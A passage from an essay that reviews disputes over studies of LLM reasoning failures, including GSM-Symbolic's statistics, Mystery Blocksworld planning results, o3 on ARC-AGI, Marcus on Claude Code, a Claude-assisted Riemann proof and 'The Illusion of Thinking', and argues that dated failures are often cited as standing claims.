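| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
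| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The commonly repeated drop of "up to 65%" describes Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with only 3.8 billion parameters, whose score fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. GPT-4o lost about half as much, and o1-preview lost less than a quarter.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer by adding two clauses that affected the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 81% to 38% and GPT-4o's from 95% to 88%, but o1-preview's rose from 93% to 94%.

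### What the Apple team concluded

In their abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and that they instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They are a little more cautious in their closing section, where they describe the models' reasoning as fragile and write that it "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning".

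This hypothesis is hedged, but it covers all the language models of the time, and in places the team went further. They fine-tuned one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, and it got no better at problems with two extra clauses. From this and a similar test with worked examples, they suggested that "scaling training data will not be helpful" for reasoning in language models, which is a forecast about a method based on very little evidence.

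Mirzadeh and colleagues did have a reason to think that a badly chosen prompt didn't fully explain the failures. In one test, they gave the models eight solved variants of the test problem without the irrelevant clause. In another, they gave eight examples of other problems that contained irrelevant clauses, with correct solutions that ignored those clauses. Neither set helped Llama3-8B or Phi-3 much. Some weaker models improved a lot with the first set, which they called notable but did not explain.

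GSM-Symbolic's own table also gives a reason not to generalise. The strongest model, o1-preview, lost the least accuracy of the seven above, and its accuracy didn't fall on longer problems. If the cause were something all language models share, we would have to explain why it affected this one so much less.

### Did new names and numbers really hurt?

Within a few weeks, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) objected to the statistics. The Apple team had treated variation in a model's score from one set of 100 variants to the next as a sign of fragile reasoning, but some variation is inevitable. If a model gets each question right with a probability of 95%, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2 questions. GPT-4o's scores on Apple's 50 sets had a standard deviation of 1.9.

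Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the originals and on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the other four, one did better on the variants.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone should solve every variant of a problem they understand and fail every variant of one they don't, so luck should matter little. That fairly describes an ideal reasoner. The models solved some variants and failed others, which shows that they were unreliable but not that they weren't reasoning, because people who understand a method also make slips. The Apple team grants this and believes the human error rate on such sums is extremely small, but didn't measure it.

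Ivanova and colleagues also noticed a problem with the numbers in the template Apple printed as an illustration. A total of 62 in the original problem had become a number between 100 and 500, and an answer of 14 had become one between 85 and 200, so the template couldn't produce the original problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that template right 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers and 82.1% with Apple's. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole decline of 5.9. But the calculation covers only one template, and for Llama3-8b-instruct it gave a gap of only 0.8 points.

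Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that the numbers in the variants are systematically larger than in the originals. They also reran 20 of the open-weight models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others and doesn't count 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. Eight models did significantly worse on the variants. But 20 such tests should produce about one false alarm, and after they corrected for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still did significantly worse, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%. Without that correction, accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect for four of the eight models.

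A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants than on the original questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. That would be overwhelming evidence of a decline if the models were independent trials, but they were all tested on the same 100 original questions, so anything that made those questions unusually easy would have widened the gap for every model. The data neither prove nor rule out a small general decline.

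The two sets of results also differ from each other, by more than 20 points for some models. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't recorded which versions of the open models they used, so Długosz and colleagues used the latest ones. Part of the gap may also come from numbers that appear to have been copied into the wrong rows of Apple's table. That table shows Gemma-7b falling from 50.0% to 25.6%, while in the re-evaluation it went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The same 25.6%, with the same margin, appears in Apple's table for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7b, and the two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. Those two models account for two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found, including the only improvement.

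### The failures that remain

Długosz and colleagues gave the eight affected models four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples, and another laid them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, which the researchers ran to get the answer. Each cell below shows accuracy on the originals, then on the variants. The last column shows results for one of the two Python prompts.

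| Model | Apple's prompt | Reworded | With headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |

The clearest case is phi-2. When a computer does the sums, the gap disappears and accuracy on the variants rises from 40% to 67%. The model could usually work out which sums to do but made mistakes in the arithmetic. This is an elicitation effect with a tool, because the weights don't change.

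The other diagnoses are less certain. Długosz and colleagues suggest that gemma-2b loses track of which number belongs to which object, and that the headings help. But its score on the original problems fell to 12% with the headings, so the gap closed largely because the model got worse at the originals. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the format changed, perhaps because it couldn't follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learnt from the training data, which the Apple team had proposed for all the models.

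All 20 models are small, and none is recent. Still, if eight models show the same symptom because of several different faults, a single conclusion about "LLMs" is unlikely to be right even for the models in the study.

### The same GPT-4o, with cleaner questions

Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused by far the biggest drops. The best evidence on these clauses comes from an independent re-run in 2026. The testers used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which was current when the Apple paper came out, and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

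Apple had not released its problems containing irrelevant clauses, so the testers made their own. They took 1,000 of Apple's published variants and had Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each, using the paper's examples as a guide. They discarded the malformed problems, and the drop on the remaining 945 matched the original almost exactly.

Then they used another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 passed. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets turned out to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the total. Another gave last month's sale price in a problem about what something costs. A typical accepted clause mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more in a problem where the customer buys fewer. On the 117 accepted problems, the models, including GPT-4o, lost between zero and two points, and none of the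 drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The testers got the better result by changing the questions. GPT-4o had the same weights as in 2024, and they kept Apple's prompt format, with its eight worked examples, which rules out the usual explanations of a successor model or a better prompt. The notation S(m, e) treats the task as fixed, but here the two sides disagree about what the task is. If a capable solver would also act on an ambiguous clause, then acting on it is about as probable whether or not the model can reason, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

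The testers tried the cleaned-up problems on GPT-4o as well as Opus 4.6. If they had tried only Opus 4.6, most readers would have concluded that newer models had overcome a weakness of GPT-4o.

The re-run has limits. Nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous, and clauses written by a model may differ from Apple's. With 117 problems and accuracy around 95%, the sampling error is about two points, so the re-run could miss a drop of three or four points, but not one of 32. The two auditors also often disagreed about which clauses to accept. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% and Opus 4.6 accepted 36%, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

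A more serious worry is that the filter removed the difficulty along with the ambiguity. Apple wanted clauses that seem relevant, and a clause that GPT-5.5 confidently classifies as irrelevant may just be easy to ignore. Giving the rejected problems to people would test this. If most people also acted on the clauses, the problems are flawed.

Some of Apple's examples are hard to excuse as ambiguous. In one, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview wrongly took off 10% and answered $261.90. The kiwi problem isn't really ambiguous either, although a pupil might reason that a teacher wouldn't mention small kiwis for nothing. Ambiguity probably explains most of GPT-4o's drop, but GPT-4o was the only one of Apple's 25 models in the re-run, and there is no good reason to extend that explanation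 to the small models, where the drops were largest. Phi-3 and Llama3-8B kept failing even after the Apple team had shown them eight examples of ignoring such clauses, which should have cleared up any doubt about what the questioner wanted.

### How a dated failure becomes a standing claim

In the abstract of Apple's GSM-Symbolic paper, "current LLMs" meant the models of autumn 2024, but a reader in 2026 will naturally take it to mean the models of 2026. Melanie Mitchell's June 2026 essay still used the study to argue that jaggedness persists.

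The pattern is older than chatbots. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers often made the best systems sound less capable than they were. His main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting text to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. People coped, but the best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result, often without saying which models had failed. An award-winning 2020 paper cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

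Bowman was right that the citation couldn't support the statement. But the statement may have been roughly correct, since XLNet still lost 20 points when distractions were added, and distracting clauses led models to make errors again in 2024. An old failure can point to a real weakness, but it doesn't show how large the weakness is now or whether it still exists.

Slow research makes this worse. Bowman looked at ten papers analysing pretrained language models, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The delay mattered because models had improved so much. On a common-sense test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96%. Programmers use the two models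 in nearly the same way, so the researchers could have run most of their analyses on DeBERTa with little extra effort.

Model releases have sped up since then. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers, compares what abstracts claim with the models that the researchers tested. It gives the example of a paper written in 2026 about GPT-4o-mini, when GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were already available. In medicine, the average time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which covers 5,775 studies. The median was three months for preprints and 21 months for randomised trials. Trials take time to run, so the studies that doctors have most reason to trust describe some of the oldest models.

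Surveys add another delay. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026), Song, Han and Goodman wrote that "significant reasoning failures persist" in language models. Where their illustrations name a model, it is mostly one from 2022 to 2024, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few name even older or weaker models, like flan-t5 and dolly-v2. Many name only an "LLM". One of these shows an "LLM" counting three a's in a short sequence that contains four, and the reader can't tell whether the failure is recent or years old.

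Such examples show that the failures occurred, but showing that they persist requires giving the same questions to a recent model. Song and colleagues discuss some newer systems, including o1 and o3-mini, and note that later models pass many of the tests of understanding other people's beliefs that GPT-3 failed. They also call for researchers to test each new model on collections of old failures, which is the right remedy. But they cite GSM-Symbolic as evidence of unreliable reasoning without mentioning the dispute over its statistics, though they report a criticism of Apple's later puzzle study in the same section.

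Bowman argued that old failures keep being cited because nobody has much reason to retest them. When a company releases a model, it reruns the tests that its previous model passed, so reports of success stay up to date. He proposed that anyone who describes a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. For GSM-Symbolic, that would mean naming GPT-4o or Phi-3-mini, giving the year, and mentioning that the clauses were meant to mislead.

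### Hype is also a problem

None of this makes companies' claims more trustworthy. Bowman thought hype was probably worst in publicity and the press, but he also found it in research, citing a well-known 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human quality. Inflated claims can lead people to use a system where its mistakes do serious harm. He also saw why researchers had become so pessimistic, since it is rational to distrust a new impressive score when earlier ones have repeatedly turned out to mean little.

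Some researchers may stress what models can't do, hoping to discourage harmful uses. Bowman expected this to backfire because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to people who insist it doesn't, and may then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased.

GSM-Symbolic is also useful against hype. In the Apple team's tests, phi-2 solved 53% of the original school problems but only 41% of the variants, so anyone who had chosen it for the first score would have been disappointed. Długosz and colleagues, who reject the Apple team's conclusion about reasoning, found an even larger drop for that model.

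## Planning, ARC and the dispute over what counts as a language model

When the Apple team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, they treated it as another language model, so its relatively small losses counted against their general conclusion. A month earlier, in September 2024, a group at Arizona State University had tested the same model on planning problems. It did far better than any model they had tried before, but they could title their paper "LLMs Still Can't Plan" because they had put o1 in a new category.

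A success can't disprove the claim that a method cannot do something if the critic doesn't count the successful system as an example of the method. Excluding the system is sometimes fair, because methods do change. Whether it is fair depends largely on whether the critic defined the method that way before the success or changed the definition afterwards.

### Stacking blocks under another name

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State introduced their planning tests in *PlanBench* (2022). In the main one, Blocksworld, the model reads that it has one hand and a table with some coloured blocks on it. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. If the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is to reverse them, the correct plan is to lift off the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one.

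The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems in different words. "Object b craves object c" means that b is on top of c, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. To make object c crave object b, the model has to use each of the four actions once: feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. This is the same plan as for the orange and blue blocks. The prompt gives all the rules, so a patient person could solve the problem on paper without thinking of blocks, but a model can't rely on the block-stacking plans it has probably read.

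The group gave successive models the same 600 problems, each with three to five blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these results for prompts without a worked example:

| Model | Plain problems | Disguised problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0.0% |
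| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.7% | 19.2% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Adding a worked example helped most of the conventional models a little with the disguised problems, but none reached 5%. To check whether o1-preview had seen the disguise in its training data, the researchers made a new one from random strings of letters and digits. The model still solved 37.3% of the problems.

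They also gave GPT-4 a more helpful prompt, which explained what each disguised term meant and suggested working out the plan with blocks, then translating it back. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems, and language models are good at translating between formats, so its score should have risen towards a third, but it reached only 10%. This suggests that the strange vocabulary wasn't GPT-4's only difficulty. Most of the disputes over GPT-3 lacked this kind of experiment.

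The wording may also have held the older models back. The prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print for the plain problems ends with "Just give the actions in the plan." A conventional model that obeys has to produce the plan straight away, while o1 first writes a long hidden chain of thought. The theorems on transformers show how much those extra steps can matter. In separate work, the group had found that chain-of-thought prompts for conventional models worked poorly on larger problems.

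### Why o1 became a "large reasoning model"

If o1-preview is a language model, its 587 correct plans out of 600 refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for small problems. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that it is something new, a "large reasoning model". They cite the announcement in which OpenAI called o1 the start of a new series and said it was "resetting the counter back to 1".

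OpenAI kept o1's design secret, so the researchers had to guess what was new. They thought it was probably a modified GPT-4o with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded useful chains of thought, and perhaps a procedure for trying several chains before choosing one. They described earlier models as "approximate retrievers", which mostly reproduce their training data, and o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

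They drew this distinction about a week after o1-preview came out. Kambhampati's earlier papers had titles such as "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-Modulo frameworks", which made no exception for language models trained to reason. By the group's own account, though, they had already argued that standard models work by approximate retrieval and were therefore unlikely to develop the step-by-step reasoning that planning needs. They decided that this explanation didn't cover o1 after o1 had succeeded.

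The way they distinguish retrievers from reasoners is circular. They write that the older models' dismal scores on the disguised problems betray "their essentially approximate retrieval nature". But if a low score makes a model a retriever and a high score makes it a reasoner, then "retrievers can't plan" is true whatever the results. Their test also doesn't clearly classify o1-preview, whose score fell from 98% to 53% and then 37% as the vocabulary became stranger. Defining the two groups by their training would avoid the circularity. The claim "models without reinforcement learning on chains of thought can't solve the disguised problems" could be refuted, and it fits the table well.

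Valmeekam and colleagues have a second defence that doesn't depend on whether o1-preview counts as a language model. They had said that retrieval alone can't solve planning "generally and robustly", and o1-preview was not robust either. On 110 larger problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. They also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having one block both above and below another. It recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

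These are good reasons not to rely on o1-preview for planning, but they describe one early checkpoint. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of the model's reasoning, which would have lowered its scores.

Before o1, the group had recommended a scaffold they call LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, a separate program checks it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. This had reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld set. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to o1 and found that its performance improved further. Any plan such a system outputs is correct, because the checker has approved it. The group counts this as a success for the combined system and holds that the language model on its own still can't plan. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, as long as people who read "LLMs can't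 plan" know that adding a checker would change the answer.

### ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to defeat memory

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can handle new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed shape. The solver then gets another grid and has to produce the correct result, square by square. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers helps little. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

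In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet restated his view that a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human text, and that a prompt fetches one for the model to apply. On this view, the model can become very skilled at tasks like those in its training data, but it can't combine its stored programs into a new one for a new task. The ARC scores seemed to fit this view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% after four years of much larger models.

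In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced results for a new OpenAI model called o3. On 100 non-public puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, which cost about $27 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle. Chollet had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve them.

The costs are less certain than the scores because ARC Prize has recalculated them twice using newer OpenAI prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for running 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same run, but the run would cost about $8,900 at ARC Prize's stated price of $80 per million tokens.

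o3's rise from 75.7% to 87.5% is an elicitation effect, since only the number of samples changed. The rise from GPT-4o's 5% is harder to explain, because OpenAI had trained o3 differently, sampled it repeatedly and included three quarters of the public ARC training puzzles in its training data. When Chollet wrote his analysis, ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 that wasn't trained on those puzzles. Separating these causes would require training GPT-4o on the same puzzles and sampling it the same number of times.

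OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested. The released version scored lower. As with GPT-3, one name refers to two checkpoints, and the 87.5% score belongs to the one that customers couldn't use.

### Chollet's account of what changed

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also thought it confirmed his view. He believed o3 was searching through many possible chains of thought while another model judged which were promising, and that each chain worked as a new program for the puzzle. On this account, o3 had fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" and was no longer the kind of system he had criticised.

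He had better grounds for this than most critics. Before o3, he had named program search guided by deep learning as the most promising route to general intelligence, so he had said in advance what kind of change would help. He was also fairly precise in claiming that researchers could not succeed by using the recipe of 2019 to 2023 to train a bigger model on more data. A model that follows that recipe and does well on ARC would refute that claim.

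It is less clear whether o3 is an example of what Chollet had recommended. ARC Prize lists two differences. Chollet had in mind programs that the system could run and check against the puzzle's examples, whereas o3's "programs" are written in ordinary language and another model has to judge them. He also believed that o3 depended on human-written reasoning examples and couldn't learn to search on its own.

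More seriously, he wrote that "we can only speculate" about how o3 works and also that its improvement "proves that architecture is everything", but the improvement can't prove that when the design is unknown. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, writes its chain of thought one token at a time, like any chatbot, and has the same architecture as the conventional model DeepSeek trained it from. So a reasoning model doesn't need a new architecture, although o3 may have had a search procedure that outsiders couldn't see. A separate dispute is whether the extra training adds an ability or makes an existing one easier to use.

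ARC scores are also an imperfect measure of adapting to novelty. According to Chollet, programs that simply tried combinations of basic operations had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and by late 2024 a large collection of low-compute contest entries could together solve 81% of one private set. Brute force can therefore solve many puzzles without adapting to novelty, which makes it a shortcut like those in the grammar tests.

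ARC Prize announced that it would follow with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and had started on a third with a different format. It had been working on the second set since 2022, long before o3, which counts against any charge that it raised the standard in response to o3. Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95%. He also said that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

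### Is Claude Code a language model?

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and ordinary programs. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. In 2022 he thought it very likely that human-level AI would need symbols built in.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus claims Claude Code as a victory for this view. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, in which a Claude model reads files, writes code and runs it. In its leaked source code, Marcus found a central file with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. He concludes that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM", and that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, along with any model that runs code.

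He is right that Claude Code isn't just a network predicting text. A model that can run a program and read the error message has help that GPT-3 didn't have. If Claude Code fixes a bug by revising the code until the tests pass, that doesn't show that the model could have fixed it in one go, so it doesn't refute a claim about unaided models.

The leaked code doesn't show that the symbolic part is what makes Claude Code good. Testing that would require running an old model in the new scaffold and a new model without it, and Marcus reports no such comparison. GPT-2 inside those 3,167 lines would still be unable to fix much software, so the network must matter a great deal too. Most commercial software also looks like a long file of if-then conditions, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part a mess.

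A reader who agreed with Marcus commented under his post that even the system around GPT-3 had used simple string matching to catch unsuitable text. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the category is wide enough to include GPT-3, and the failures Marcus collected in 2020 count against the approach he supports.

Marcus set part of this boundary before Claude Code existed. He dates his case for combining the two approaches to a book he published in 2001, and his 2022 promise to admit he was wrong covered only a model that was just bigger, which Claude Code isn't. But he decided after Claude Code appeared that ordinary software around a model satisfies his demand for symbols. In 2022, many people would have understood him to mean symbol manipulation built into the system's way of thinking, which is a much stronger requirement.

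### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. If true, the hypothesis would give mathematicians the best possible bounds on how many primes there are up to a given size.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers had accepted it and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

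Alpöge writes that he had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas seemed to work together, and that he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced me".

The proof builds on the mathematician Stepanov's argument for a related but easier problem. That argument uses repeated zeros, such as the triple zero of (x − 1)³ at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, a technique for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift acts as one more repetition. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which is √X lifts for a sum up to X, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

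Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and that parts of his account paraphrase Claude's summaries. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) dates the work from October 6 to November 16. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced, so another company's work also helped.

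In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to claims that AI had done it alone. He stressed Alpöge's guidance and the role of Lean and its library Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had spent years building. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, a spectacular success that didn't carry over to much else.

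Marcus's description of Alpöge's guidance agrees with Alpöge's own. Marcus also writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done the work on its own. But Claude's success with a mathematician's help doesn't show what it would have done without that help. Marcus is assuming a failure that nobody has observed, much as people who misattribute a success assume a pass.

The closest thing to a test came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to attack the hypothesis and could not resolve it, but had found a related new result. This gives Marcus some support, but it was one attempt, made three months earlier, before OpenAI's October result, and perhaps with an older model.

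Lean's role in checking the result is also separate from any role it had in finding the proof. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof, so mathematicians accept it only because Lean and the other checkers verified it. The symbolic part was therefore essential for confidence in the result. Marcus goes further and says the solution itself "depended heavily" on Lean, which he describes as a symbolic solving system. Alpöge writes that he and Claude formalised the argument, and credits the ideas to his simplified setting and to Claude's suggestions. Lean may have helped them rule out wrong approaches, but his account doesn't mention this.

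Some of what Marcus wrote went out of date almost immediately. He called the proof hardly elegant at 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's note. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge soon admitted the proof had been padded to that length as a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. On November 25, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines. It passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) ran in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

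His point about checking, which he says he made in 2024, holds up better. A mathematical proof can be checked automatically, while a diagnosis or a business plan usually can't, so he expected methods based on checking to help mathematics more than other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, draws a very different lesson from this. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that such methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. They disagree about how much of the world can be checked the way mathematics can, and the proof doesn't settle that.

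Critics can also redefine the task rather than the system. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so what Alpöge released isn't one. Mathematicians have long wanted proofs to explain as well as convince, and the complaint that nobody understands this one is fair. But the article's introduction presents this definition as a radical new one, and the article appeared after the success. Rubinstein is drafting a readable guide, which is 265 pages long and still incomplete. If he or someone else finishes such a guide, the same argument could become a proof under this definition without any change in what Claude did.

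### When is a new category fair?

The best defence of these critics is that a real change of method deserves a new name. Minsky and Papert's theorem about single-layer perceptrons remained true after networks with hidden layers learned to compute parity. Similarly, o1-preview solved 317 disguised planning problems, while the best conventional model solved five with the same kind of prompt. Calling both models "LLMs" without distinguishing them would have hidden the most useful fact in the results, that something OpenAI changed had made an enormous difference.

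By contrast, a claim predicts nothing if its author revises it whenever a system succeeds. Suppose someone says that no pure language model can do a task, then decides after every success that the system wasn't pure. The claim fits a pass as well as a failure, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no test result can make the claim more or less credible.

All three critics had a theory before the success, and all three decided afterwards how the new system fitted into it:

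| Critic | Position before the success | Decision after the success |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati's group | Models that work by approximate retrieval are unlikely to plan | o1 is a reasoner, not a retriever |
| Chollet | Bigger GPTs won't be enough, but program search guided by deep learning is promising | o3 carries out such a search |
| Marcus | AI needs symbols as well as neural networks | The software around Claude supplies the symbols, and so does Lean |

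Chollet has the strongest case, because he described both the method he expected to fail and the kind of change he expected to work. Kambhampati's group can defend a claim about training that is narrower than the one in their paper's title. Marcus's category is the loosest, since almost any useful AI product includes some ordinary software.

The narrower claims also matter less to most readers. As of late 2026, the leading chatbots write long chains of thought and run code, which the critics would put in a different category. But someone who reads that "LLMs can't plan" will probably think it describes the chatbot they use.

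A critic can avoid the objection by defining the class of models by how developers build them, and by saying in advance which result would count against the claim. For Kambhampati's group, that result could be a model with no reinforcement learning on chains of thought solving half of the disguised problems. Marcus's 2022 condition, a model that is only bigger, was a good one of this kind, but it has become hard to test because the leading companies now also change the training and add tools as they scale up.

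## Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic published a second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models. They gave the models longer and longer puzzles until every model failed. They took these failures as a sign of a limit in how such models reason, and other people drew much larger conclusions. The debate since then has mostly been about one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, and whether writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake tests reasoning at all.

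### Four puzzles and no partial credit

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a single row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of a puzzle that Kambhampati's group used. The researchers could make each puzzle longer by adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks.

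"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model trained on R1's output. For comparison, it also tested Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model that R1 came from. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

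On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Claude solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles but almost none with eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy fell sharply at nine. Claude also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings to solve.

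Two other results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

### What Apple concluded, and what others concluded

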